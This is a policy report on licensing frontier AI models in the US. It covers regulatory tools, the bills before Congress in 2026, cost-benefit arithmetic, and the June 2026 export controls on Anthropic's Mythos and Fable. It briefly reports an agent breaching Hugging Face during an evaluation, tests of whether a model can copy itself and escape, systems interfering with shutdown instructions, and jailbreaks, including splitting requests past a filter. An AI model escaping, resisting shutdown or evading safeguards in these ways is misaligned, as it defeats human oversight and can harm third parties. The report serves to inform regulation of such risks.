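# Licensing advanced AI systems: how a regulator could turn safety disclosures into conditions for release

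## What a license for AI is and what it would rest on

A license is government permission, granted in advance and revocable, to do something that would be illegal without it. A license for advanced AI would apply to developers of *frontier models*, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as those OpenAI and Google build. Depending on the proposal, a developer would need a license to train, use or release such a model. Proposals also differ on whether the license should apply to the model or to the company. *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes federal charters that would apply to the company.

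A driver's license is a familiar example. Nobody may drive without one, and the state tests applicants before issuing it. The state can attach conditions, such as wearing glasses while driving, and can revoke the license of a dangerous driver.

Debates on AI policy often confuse licensing with several lighter tools. Registration puts a name and some facts on an official list, as when parents register a birth, and the registrar cannot refuse. Notification means telling an authority about an event without having to wait for an answer, as an employer does after a serious accident at work. Voluntary certification is a seal of approval that a seller may choose to earn, such as a fair-trade label, which a coffee company does not need to sell its coffee. An audit is an outsider's check against a standard. An accountant who examines a company's books each year, for example, has no say in whether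 the company may go on trading. A halt power lets a government stop something already under way, as when a safety agency orders a dangerous toy off the shelves, even though the maker never needed the agency's permission to sell it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill pending in the House of Representatives, would create a halt power for AI by letting the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful systems to be slowed or shut down, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

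A license requires the developer to make its case before releasing a product, whereas a halt power requires the regulator to learn of the danger, decide and intervene while people are already using it. A licensing law could include a *default approval* rule, which lets the developer go ahead if the regulator misses its deadline. Without such a rule, release has to wait for the regulator, so licensing is the most protective of these tools when the regulator is competent and the most burdensome when the regulator is slow or mistaken.

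### The life of a frontier model

A government could require a developer to get permission at several stages of a model's life. The first is training, in which a program processes a vast body of text, computer code and other data and adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts such data well. This can take several months. The usual measure of its scale is *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper that much of the later debate starts from, suggested 10²⁶ FLOP as one possible threshold for regulation, perhaps more than any model had used by then. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, more reliably than it can predict what the finished model will be able to do.

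The next stage is internal use, when the developer's staff and hired testers work with the model before its public release, if it is released at all. OpenAI spent more than six months on GPT-4 between the end of training and its release, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in 2023. During this stage, thieves can steal the weights, and the model can do damage during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast reported that the breach began inside an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A license required only for release would therefore not have covered it.

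*Release* means making the model available to people outside the company. The term in most laws is "deployment". A developer that offers its model as a service keeps the weights on computers it controls, so it can restrict or withdraw access later. It loses that ability if it publishes the weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy. Weights shared with a limited group may still spread. When Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them on several websites within a week, in breach of Meta's terms.

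Customers can modify a model after its release. They can *fine-tune* it (train it further on their own, narrower data), connect it to search engines and other software, or find better ways to ask it questions. Anderljung and colleagues point out that each of these can add abilities that tests before release did not detect. Faults can also surface late. Years after GPT-3's release, a user found a string of characters that made it malfunction. A test result therefore describes a model as it was on the day of the test, with the tools it had then.

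Four more terms recur below. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability at which extra duties begin, such as the point at which a model would let a non-expert make a chemical weapon. A *safety framework* is a developer's written rules on which risks it tests for, which thresholds it uses, and what it does when a model reaches one. California has required large developers to publish theirs since January 2026, according to Tam's *United States*, a survey for the law firm Baker McKenzie. A *system card* is the report a developer publishes with a particular model on its tests, risks and safeguards. The GPT-4 system card assessed dangers by how much easier the model made a harmful task than it already was. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Unlike a system card, which can list results and leave readers to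 interpret them, a safety case has to reach a conclusion and defend it.

### Why the regulator depends on the developer

Nobody can inspect an AI model the way a fire inspector counts the exits in a theater. People can learn little by looking at a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, and they discover its abilities mainly through testing and use. The developer has the model, the computers to run it on, the staff who trained it and the records of how customers use it. The regulator starts with none of these, so it depends on *safety disclosures*, which are any safety information a developer gives to a regulator or the public, including test results and information about safeguards, incidents and plans.

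Anderljung and colleagues list several ways for a regulator to get this information. It can invite developers to volunteer it, require them to report it (as US securities law has required of listed companies since 1934), send auditors, or protect employees who come forward. All four rely on what people inside or close to the company know. Drug regulation also relies on companies for evidence, since drug makers run the trials on which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bases its decisions. But a drug trial addresses a fairly narrow question about one use of one substance. A general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to test them all, and the developer's own knowledge has gaps. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2023 that some of what a model can do emerges only once a million people have it.

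A licensing regulator would thus have to decide using incomplete evidence from an applicant with a strong interest in the outcome. It would need enough expertise of its own to notice what an application leaves out. Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator without this expertise is liable to capture, meaning it ends up serving the industry it oversees. The regulator would also have to protect the information it received. A detailed account of how a model can help an attacker is useful to attackers, so they recommend that regulators collect only what they clearly need and show it to few people.

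If these difficulties are manageable, disclosures can supply the content of the license. They show what can go wrong, the regulator writes requirements from them, and later releases must meet those requirements. Suppose a developer reports that its new model can break into widely used software, that a filter blocks most such requests, and that testers got past the filter by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces. The regulator could then require every model with that ability to have a filter. It could also require outside testers to try the same trick before release, and refuse permission until the filter holds. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025 contains the first half of this sequence. Developers would have to submit advanced systems for testing before release, according to MacKenzie in *Sen. Hawley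 Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. The results would inform a permanent framework that the Energy secretary would develop, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The weakness of this approach is that requirements drawn from one model's faults may miss new faults in later models.

### Where the idea came from

Licensing became a prominent proposal in the United States on May 16, 2023, when Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing records that, when asked which rules he would make, he first proposed a new agency that would license every project above a set level of capability and could revoke the license. He also proposed safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before release (for instance, a test of whether it can copy itself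 and escape onto other computers), and audits by independent experts. Senator Lindsey Graham compared this to nuclear power, where a commission must license a reactor before anyone can build it, and Altman agreed. However, Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the scheme for systems that might come on the way to artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system as able as people across most intellectual work), not for the models of that day.

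Gary Marcus, a researcher and frequent critic of the industry, proposed regulating AI much as drugs are regulated. A developer would have to present a safety case, showing qualified outside scientists why the benefits outweigh the harms, and an agency would monitor the product after release, with authority to recall it. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both men about the need for a new agency. She wanted existing regulators to enforce rules for particular uses of AI, and she feared that building a new body would delay action on present harms. When Graham pressed her, she allowed that some tools might need a license. In reply to her, Senator Christopher Coons said that existing regulators lack money and legal powers, and Senator Hirono observed that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, which makes it hard to sort systems by use. Hirono's point matters more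 the more general a model is, and it remains the best reason to regulate the model as well as its applications.

Altman's support was some evidence that a leading developer thought it could operate under a license, but it came from a company that could afford to comply. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI down, as Fortune (2025) reported. The two views are compatible, but his emphasis had changed considerably.

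Blumenthal and Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the subcommittee that had heard Altman, turned the idea into a legislative outline in September 2023. Its text, in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), combines several of the tools described above. Developers would register with an independent oversight body and give it information about their models. To hold a license, they would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before release, data governance, and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules. The outline covers models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, as well as "sophisticated general-purpose" models. It names GPT-4 as an example of the latter, so it would have licensed systems that Altman had told the senators to leave alone. It does not define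 "sophisticated" or set a standard for testing programs. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, remarked that appropriate licensing would first require defining its key elements. Blumenthal hoped to have legislation by the end of that year, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, but no licensing law followed.

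The fullest early argument for licensing is the white paper by Anderljung and 23 co-authors from universities, policy institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They start from three problems: dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, safeguards on a widely used model are hard to make reliable, and models spread through publication, imitation and theft. They argue that regulation would therefore need processes for setting safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and mechanisms to make developers comply. Licensing is the strictest of these compliance mechanisms, above voluntary certification and an authority that fines offenders.

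One argument for licensing the release of AI models is that fines come only after the harm. Aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking all require permission first. A developer would likewise have to show that it meets safety standards before releasing a model widely, and keep meeting them afterwards. The proposed standards tie the terms of release to the assessed risk. A model that almost certainly poses no severe risk would face no extra restrictions. If the assessment left real uncertainty, the developer would monitor the model closely for perhaps a year. A model with some dangerous uses could be released with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers. A model whose severe risks nobody can confidently contain would not be released. Developers would repeat a lighter version of the assessment regularly, for example every three months.

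Requiring a license only at release may be too late, so the paper also considers a license for development. Thieves can take a model before release, the line between internal use and deployment is blurry, and a company may use a model without ever releasing it. A development license could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. Such licenses have fewer precedents, but experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who possess certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government and submit to inspections.

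These comparisons support requiring permission before release more than they support any particular license. An aviation authority has settled tests to apply, but Anderljung and colleagues concede that no robust and comprehensive set of tests for dangerous AI capabilities existed when they wrote. Without one, a regulator has few standards to hold an applicant to. They would reserve licensing for the riskiest activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and thought that imposing it on the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They also worried that licenses might concentrate power in the companies that hold them, and that governments might abuse the power to refuse them. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary for general readers, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager left open whether licensing was yet warranted or feasible, and called suspicion of the paper's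 industry co-authors "healthy".

As of early December 2026, no US statute requires a license for a frontier model. Several bills on testing, audits and shutdown powers are before Congress, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain. Meanwhile, the government now clears some models before release, though this practice is contested.

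## Deciding whether to require a license or only disclosure

A government can choose among five levels of control over frontier models: public disclosure, disclosure with an audit, the power to order a halt, government review before release, and a license. They differ mainly in what can happen when someone finds a developer's safety disclosures alarming.

If the law requires only public disclosure, the developer must publish its safety framework and test results, and it breaks the law only if it publishes nothing or publishes falsehoods. Any pressure to hold a model back comes from customers, investors and the press. Even if the model is audited, the developer can release it despite the auditor's criticism. Amodei asked Congress for roughly this kind of disclosure requirement in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, he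 wanted developers of powerful models to disclose how they test them and to publish their plans for reducing risk before release.

A halt power lets the government stop a model if it can show grounds. Review before release requires official tests before launch, but the law may not give the testers a veto. A license includes that veto and puts the burden of proof on the developer.

### The bills before Congress

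Bills tend to mix these levels. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), for example, combines disclosure, audits and a halt power. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026 with two more sponsors from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the duties. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they do. Because the auditor would only hold a company to its own rules, which may be weak, the very largest developers would also have to retain an *independent verification organization*, an outside body that judges whether the company's precautions are good enough.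 If this organization concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model.

The act would require a license only for verifiers, and developers would not need permission to release a model. The Secretary's orders could cover development and internal use, so the government could in principle stop a model before its release. However, the Secretary would have to justify each order, and it would expire within months unless renewed.

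Such a statute would restrain the government as well as the companies, because the Secretary's orders would become the only way for a federal body to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Without such a statute, the government can use older powers that were not designed for frontier AI and give the affected company no due process. LawAI, a legal research group, has argued that this is a serious problem that Congress should fix as soon as possible. A developer might therefore prefer a statutory halt power, or even a license with published criteria, to no AI statute at all.

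The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) centers on a power to shut down AI systems. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes authority over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text is narrower (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident can qualify without hurting anyone, for example if a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down. The definition excludes anything that happens in structured testing, however, so a breach that began inside an evaluation, as the one at Hugging Face did, might not qualify.

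The Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) goes further, requiring review before release. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes it as a mandatory federal review system, which the Energy Department would have to set up within 90 days of enactment. Developers that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day. Jayapal's bank-style charters would come closer to a license, since a bank charter is permission to operate a bank. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes beyond licensing. According to Crowell & Moring, it would forbid the release of AI superintelligence and halt work on advanced AI until the country has a federal agency to guard against the dangers.

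Obernolte and Trahan first published their ideas in June as a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they then split it up because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the safety bill went to two. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, but by the end of that month the partnership was in doubt. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte. Her version would add duties for *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to develop its own successors largely without people.

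The table lists the main proposals, from lightest to heaviest, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Central power | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Disclosure, yearly audit, emergency orders | Referred to House Energy and Commerce and to House Science; 11 cosponsors in mid-November | LegiScan; Crowell & Moring |
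| Trahan's rewrite of H.R. 9925 | Trahan (D) | Wider incident reporting; disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement | In preparation; Obernolte has not signed on | Lau and colleagues |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Shutdown orders after a covered incident | Introduced July 23, 2026; Lieu plans to push it in the next Congress | U.S. House of Representatives; Crowell & Moring |
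| SAFE AI Act | Sen. Mark Warner (D) | Testing and verification led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology | Part of a framework that Warner released in July 2026 | Crowell & Moring |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Mandatory testing by the Energy Department | Referred to Senate Commerce on September 29, 2025 | Legisletter |
| Federal charters | Jayapal (D) | Bank-style charter for the company | Framework, 2026 | Broadband Breakfast |
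| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban on release; pause on advanced development | Introduced in both houses in September 2026 | Crowell & Moring |

Any of these bills that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats for Democrats in the next Congress. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but too few in either chamber to override a presidential veto.

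The level of regulation chosen federally may also bind the states. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. A state that found the federal audits too weak could not require stricter ones. Trahan's rewrite would override only state laws less stringent than the federal one, so states could still go further. This difference matters nearly as much as the level of regulation to anyone who thinks disclosure may prove inadequate.

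### Lawsuits or rules in advance

A legislature should also ask whether it needs any of these tools. A company that harms people can already be sued, and the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to take care. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell set out four factors for deciding when that is enough and when the state should make rules in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, how likely it is to escape a suit, and what each system costs to run.

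Liability works well when a company understands its risks better than a regulator does, because the company can then pick the cheapest effective precaution. Frontier developers know more than regulators about most of what their models can do, which favors liability. But their advantage is limited because, as Ball (2025) observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. The government also probably knows more about a few dangers. A developer can find out whether its model will explain how to make a nerve agent, but government weapons scientists are better placed to judge whether the explanation would work.

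A company's limited ability to pay for harm is a reason to require a license. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, and the company could pay at most $5 billion before going bankrupt. The expected harm to society is $500 million, but the company's expected bill is only $50 million. It would therefore turn down a $100 million safeguard that removes the risk entirely, even though the safeguard is worth five times that to society. Insurance could narrow this gap if insurers were willing to cover such losses, but no company could fully compensate for a disaster that killed thousands of people.

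A company may also avoid liability. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the victims must trace the attack to the model and then persuade a court to hold the developer liable as well as the criminal. Both are difficult, especially when the attacker ran a copy of published weights that left no record with the developer. If victims succeed half the time, the expected bill in the example falls to $25 million. The problem is smaller for a hosted model because investigators can examine the developer's logs.

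Liability usually costs less to administer than licensing, because courts spend money only after something has gone wrong, while a regulator examines harmless products along with dangerous ones. Frontier AI is a partial exception because only a few companies build such models, so a regulator would have few applicants. But Ball notes that developers adjust their models almost weekly. Reviewing every adjustment would soon become far too expensive, so a license makes sense only if it exempts minor updates.

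On balance, Shavell's tests favor some regulation in advance for the largest harms, because companies could not pay for them, and for misuse, because victims would struggle to sue. Lawsuits look sufficient for ordinary faults, such as a chatbot giving a customer the wrong refund. Shavell thought a society could use both regulation and lawsuits, and a licensed developer could still be liable for damage. But his tests cannot show that a license is better than a compulsory audit, since both are regulation in advance. The choice between them depends on what making developers wait for permission achieves.

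### What a delay has to achieve

Here is an illustrative calculation, with invented figures. A review delays the release of a model, and the delay costs society $500 million in lost benefits. The harm to avoid is a disaster costing $50 billion. If the review lowers the chance of that disaster by one percentage point, it prevents an expected loss of 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, and exactly pays for itself. In general the review is worthwhile if

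reduction in probability × size of harm > cost of delay.

The reduction needed to break even is therefore the cost of delay divided by the size of the harm:

| Cost of delay | Size of harm | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $50 billion | 1 percentage point |
| $500 million | $500 billion | 0.1 points |
| $500 million | $5 billion | 10 points |
| $100 million | $50 billion | 0.2 points |
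| $2 billion | $50 billion | 4 points |

Whether to require a license depends heavily on the size of the possible harm. The FRONTIER Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than $1 billion of property damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A delay that costs $500 million would have to lower the probability of a $1 billion loss by 50 percentage points to justify its cost. So a threshold that is sensible for disclosure, which costs little, could be much too low for a license.

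The reduction in probability is the hardest figure to estimate, and it depends on both the model and the regulator. If a model has a 2% chance of causing the disaster and the review would prevent half of such disasters, the reduction is one percentage point. A weak regulator that prevents only a tenth of them would achieve the same reduction only if the model's risk were 10%. Nobody has measured the risk or the share of disasters a review would prevent for a frontier model. In the example, a reduction of 0.01 points would be worth $5 million and one of 5 points would be worth $2.5 billion, so informed people can disagree about licensing just because they disagree about the danger.

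The cost of delay is easier to estimate, but also easy to exaggerate. A developer's lost revenue can overstate the loss to society, because some customers will use a competitor's model or last year's version in the meantime. But if the new model would have sped up medical research or found flaws in hospital software, the loss to society could exceed the lost revenue. The regulator will also delay harmless models. If it reviews ten models at $500 million each and only one carries a risk that the review can reduce, the benefit from that one must cover $5 billion. If the potential harm is $50 billion, the review must lower its probability by ten percentage points.

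A regulator should also judge a license only by what it adds to the next lighter tool. If disclosure with a halt power costs $50 million and lowers the risk by 0.7 percentage points, while a license costs $500 million and lowers it by the full point, the extra 0.3 points are worth $150 million but cost $450 million. The halt power is then the better choice, even though the license looked acceptable compared with doing nothing. The result changes if the developer intends to publish the weights, because no order can recall the copies. The halt power then achieves much less, and the license adds most of the percentage point. The case for requiring permission in advance is therefore strongest for releases that nobody can undo.

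The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a rougher version of this calculation. It counts risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. The bill assigns this judgment to the verification organizations, but a licensing regulator could apply the same standard.

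To deter a developer from skipping the review, fines alone would have to exceed the cost of the delay. In the example, a 90-day delay costs the developer $500 million, or about $5.6 million a day. If the only penalty were $1 million a day, the minimum in S. 2938, the developer would save money by releasing the model and paying the fine. The regulator would need either higher fines or the power to stop the release.

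### Objections to licensing

Reliable tests are still scarce, as Anderljung and colleagues conceded they were in 2023. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a proposed federal framework, objects that the framework relies on things that do not yet exist, including evaluation methods, measures of loss of control, and a supply of certified assessors. The institute expects these to take years to build, and warns that if Congress displaces state laws first, there may be a period with no working rules.

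The lack of reliable tests is a serious problem for licensing, but it also weakens audits and halt powers. Without tests, a verification organization could not weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, and a Secretary could hardly find that a risk was imminent. A model that nobody can assess would go on sale if no license were required, whereas a licensing regulator would have to either delay it or give it an approval that means little. Such an approval may be the worst outcome, since it would reassure the public for no good reason. Congress could reduce this danger by starting with compulsory testing, as S. 2938 does, and adding a veto for each type of harm once there are reliable tests for it. It would also need to employ people who can run the tests. A bill in the previous Congress, S. 5616, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier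 models, but Congress did not pass it.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, argues in *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024) that licensing AI would shut out competitors. The FCC oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves, and in Wheeler's experience these licenses excluded everyone but the few who were chosen and created near-monopolies.

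The airwaves are an unusual case because two radio stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so the FCC has to exclude someone. AI models don't interfere with each other, so a regulator could license every developer that meets the standard, just as states license every driver who passes the test. It could also exempt small firms. The FRONTIER Act's audits, for instance, would apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Wheeler's worry is more persuasive for a company that has only just grown large enough to need a license. A hypothetical application that costs $20 million is 2% of a $1 billion budget but 0.2% of a $10 billion one. Quick decisions would help newcomers most, because a newcomer with a single product earns nothing while it waits, whereas an established rival can go on selling its previous model.

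Wheeler also doubts that a license can work when capable models are available for free. He compares them to pirate radio stations, including one the FCC shut down that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Training a frontier model takes far more equipment than that, so a license could still cover the frontier. But Ball estimates that the cost of any given capability falls about tenfold each year. At that rate, developers that no regulator is watching could match today's $1 billion model for $10 million in two years. A license would therefore mostly delay the spread of such capabilities, and the delay would be much more valuable if others used it to repair vulnerable software or prepare vaccines.

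Wheeler has stronger evidence on regulatory capture. Broadcast licenses originally came with expectations about fairness, competition and a diversity of voices, and he says these eroded or disappeared at the industry's urging. An AI regulator could be even more vulnerable, because it would deal with a handful of very rich companies that employ most of the experts. Lighter tools have the same weakness, since developers would pay their own auditors and verifiers. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by forbidding auditors and developers from holding financial interests in each other, and by requiring the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the verifiers' independence. But a captured licensing agency can do more damage than a captured auditor, because it can keep a rival off the market. Published criteria, written reasons for each refusal and a right of appeal would make this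 harder to hide.

Wheeler's account of the one agency he chaired cannot show how licensing works in general. He calls for binding standards on the effects of AI, which would apply to every provider, and for a new federal agency to enforce them. His model is the FCC's standard for devices that emit radio signals, which even the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo had to meet. That example somewhat undermines his conclusion, because US rules generally forbid a company to sell such a device until it has gone through an FCC authorization procedure. The toy therefore needed a kind of permission in advance, though any number of manufacturers could obtain it.

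Ball would rely on private bodies instead. He argues that a centralized government regulator is unlikely to adapt quickly enough, and at least one good example supports him. Many legal thresholds identify frontier models by properties such as training compute. These thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier but acquired much of their ability in a later round of training. Under his proposal, the government would authorize several private bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, to certify developers. Developers could join voluntarily and, in return for being certified, would be protected from tort suits (claims for damages) over their customers' misuse of their models.

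Competition among certifiers could produce better tests sooner. It could also reward the least demanding certifier, though Ball includes safeguards against this. The reward for joining, protection from liability, is a bigger problem. A company that could never pay a $50 billion judgment gains little from protection against one, so the scheme appeals least to the developers that lawsuits deter least. Developers that do join lose part of their financial reason to prevent misuse, and the certifier has to make up for that loss.

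A government could make the scheme mandatory and still keep much of the flexibility. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to use a verifier, and each verifier would propose its own methods. The government would have to revoke a verifier's license if new technology made those methods obsolete. A licensing agency could use private verifiers in the same way but keep the final decision on release. The tests could then change every few months without a new law, and a developer that failed them would still have to wait to release its system.

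## Finding the legal power, and the US release controls of 2026

A regulator can make a developer delay a release only if a law gives it that power. Without a licensing statute, a federal agency that wants to delay a release has to rely on laws written for other purposes. LawAI reviewed eleven groups of these laws in a 2024 memo, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, and concluded that they could support parts of a licensing system but not a full one. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law against two of the most capable models in the world, and their developer took both offline within hours.

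### What the older statutes allow

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, is the best existing basis for compulsory disclosure. Section 705 lets the president collect information for the national defense, by subpoena if necessary. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI appears to have relied on it to make developers report on their training runs, their protection of model weights, and the results of *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. LawAI's memo dismisses the main public objections to this use of the act as legally dubious, but notes that earlier governments had used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry, whereas Biden's order required reports indefinitely. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The act was due to expire that September, so an agency would have to check what Congress had renewed before using it now.

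The act offers much weaker support for refusing permission. Title I lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities", so in theory the government could effectively license training by reserving scarce AI chips for developers that meet its safety requirements. LawAI thought this unlikely. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and during the Covid-19 pandemic the government used the act to speed up the production of masks and ventilators, not to stop a product.

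Export control law comes closer to a true license. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can forbid a company to send certain goods, software or data abroad without a license. It can do this without writing a general rule, by sending one company an "is informed" letter saying that a particular kind of export now needs a license. BIS used such a letter in August 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of certain chips to China and Russia with immediate effect. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's home country, known as a *deemed export*.

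This power does not cover releases only to Americans, and it generally exempts software that a company has published for anyone to use. It therefore usually cannot stop a developer from posting a model's weights on the internet, the kind of release for which advance permission matters most.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) has a similar foreign focus. A president who declares an emergency arising wholly or substantially abroad can block transactions involving foreign countries or nationals. LawAI suggests that a president might use the act to make American developers pass a safety evaluation before they sell subscriptions overseas. But Congress has exempted "informational materials" from the act, and lawyers disagree about whether these include model weights.

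The government can also set safety conditions as a customer. LawAI expected courts to uphold an order that put safety clauses in all federal AI contracts, and such a clause could forbid a contractor to publish a powerful model before an approved review. A company could avoid the clause by giving up government business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies over "unfair or deceptive" practices, and some of its settlements have required companies to delete models built with illegally collected data. But it would have to proceed case by case, and it has little experience with weapons or national security.

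### The June order and the June letter

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The White House's main response was Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified benchmarks to decide which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. A draft that Trump declined to sign in May allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access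 to frontier models*.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer applies only to that section, and another clause preserves all the powers that agencies already have under statute.

*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) warned that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. It added that hackers might target the government's new store of sensitive details about models. The order also provided no new money.

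Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. Its key sentence, which appears in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required Anthropic to apply for a license before exporting either model to any country, or to any foreign person "wherever located", until further notice. Anthropic understood this to include its own foreign employees. The Next Web (2026) explained that Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

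Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not set out the evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that thousands of hours of red-teaming, some of it with the US government, had not produced a jailbreak that worked broadly. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identified Amazon as the partner that had reported the jailbreak. Anthropic had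 a strong interest in playing down the jailbreak, and the government has not published enough for outsiders to judge who was right.

Commerce relaxed the controls in two steps. On June 26 it let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 without a license. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated the risk of diversion and Lutnick found the safeguards appropriate. On June 30 Commerce withdrew the license requirement for both models. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable and future models". These promises resemble license conditions, but the government negotiated them with one company instead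 of writing a rule for the whole industry.

OpenAI had meanwhile released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26. It said it was limiting the launch at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. OpenAI complied without any known legal order. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. By then the limited preview had lasted 12 days.

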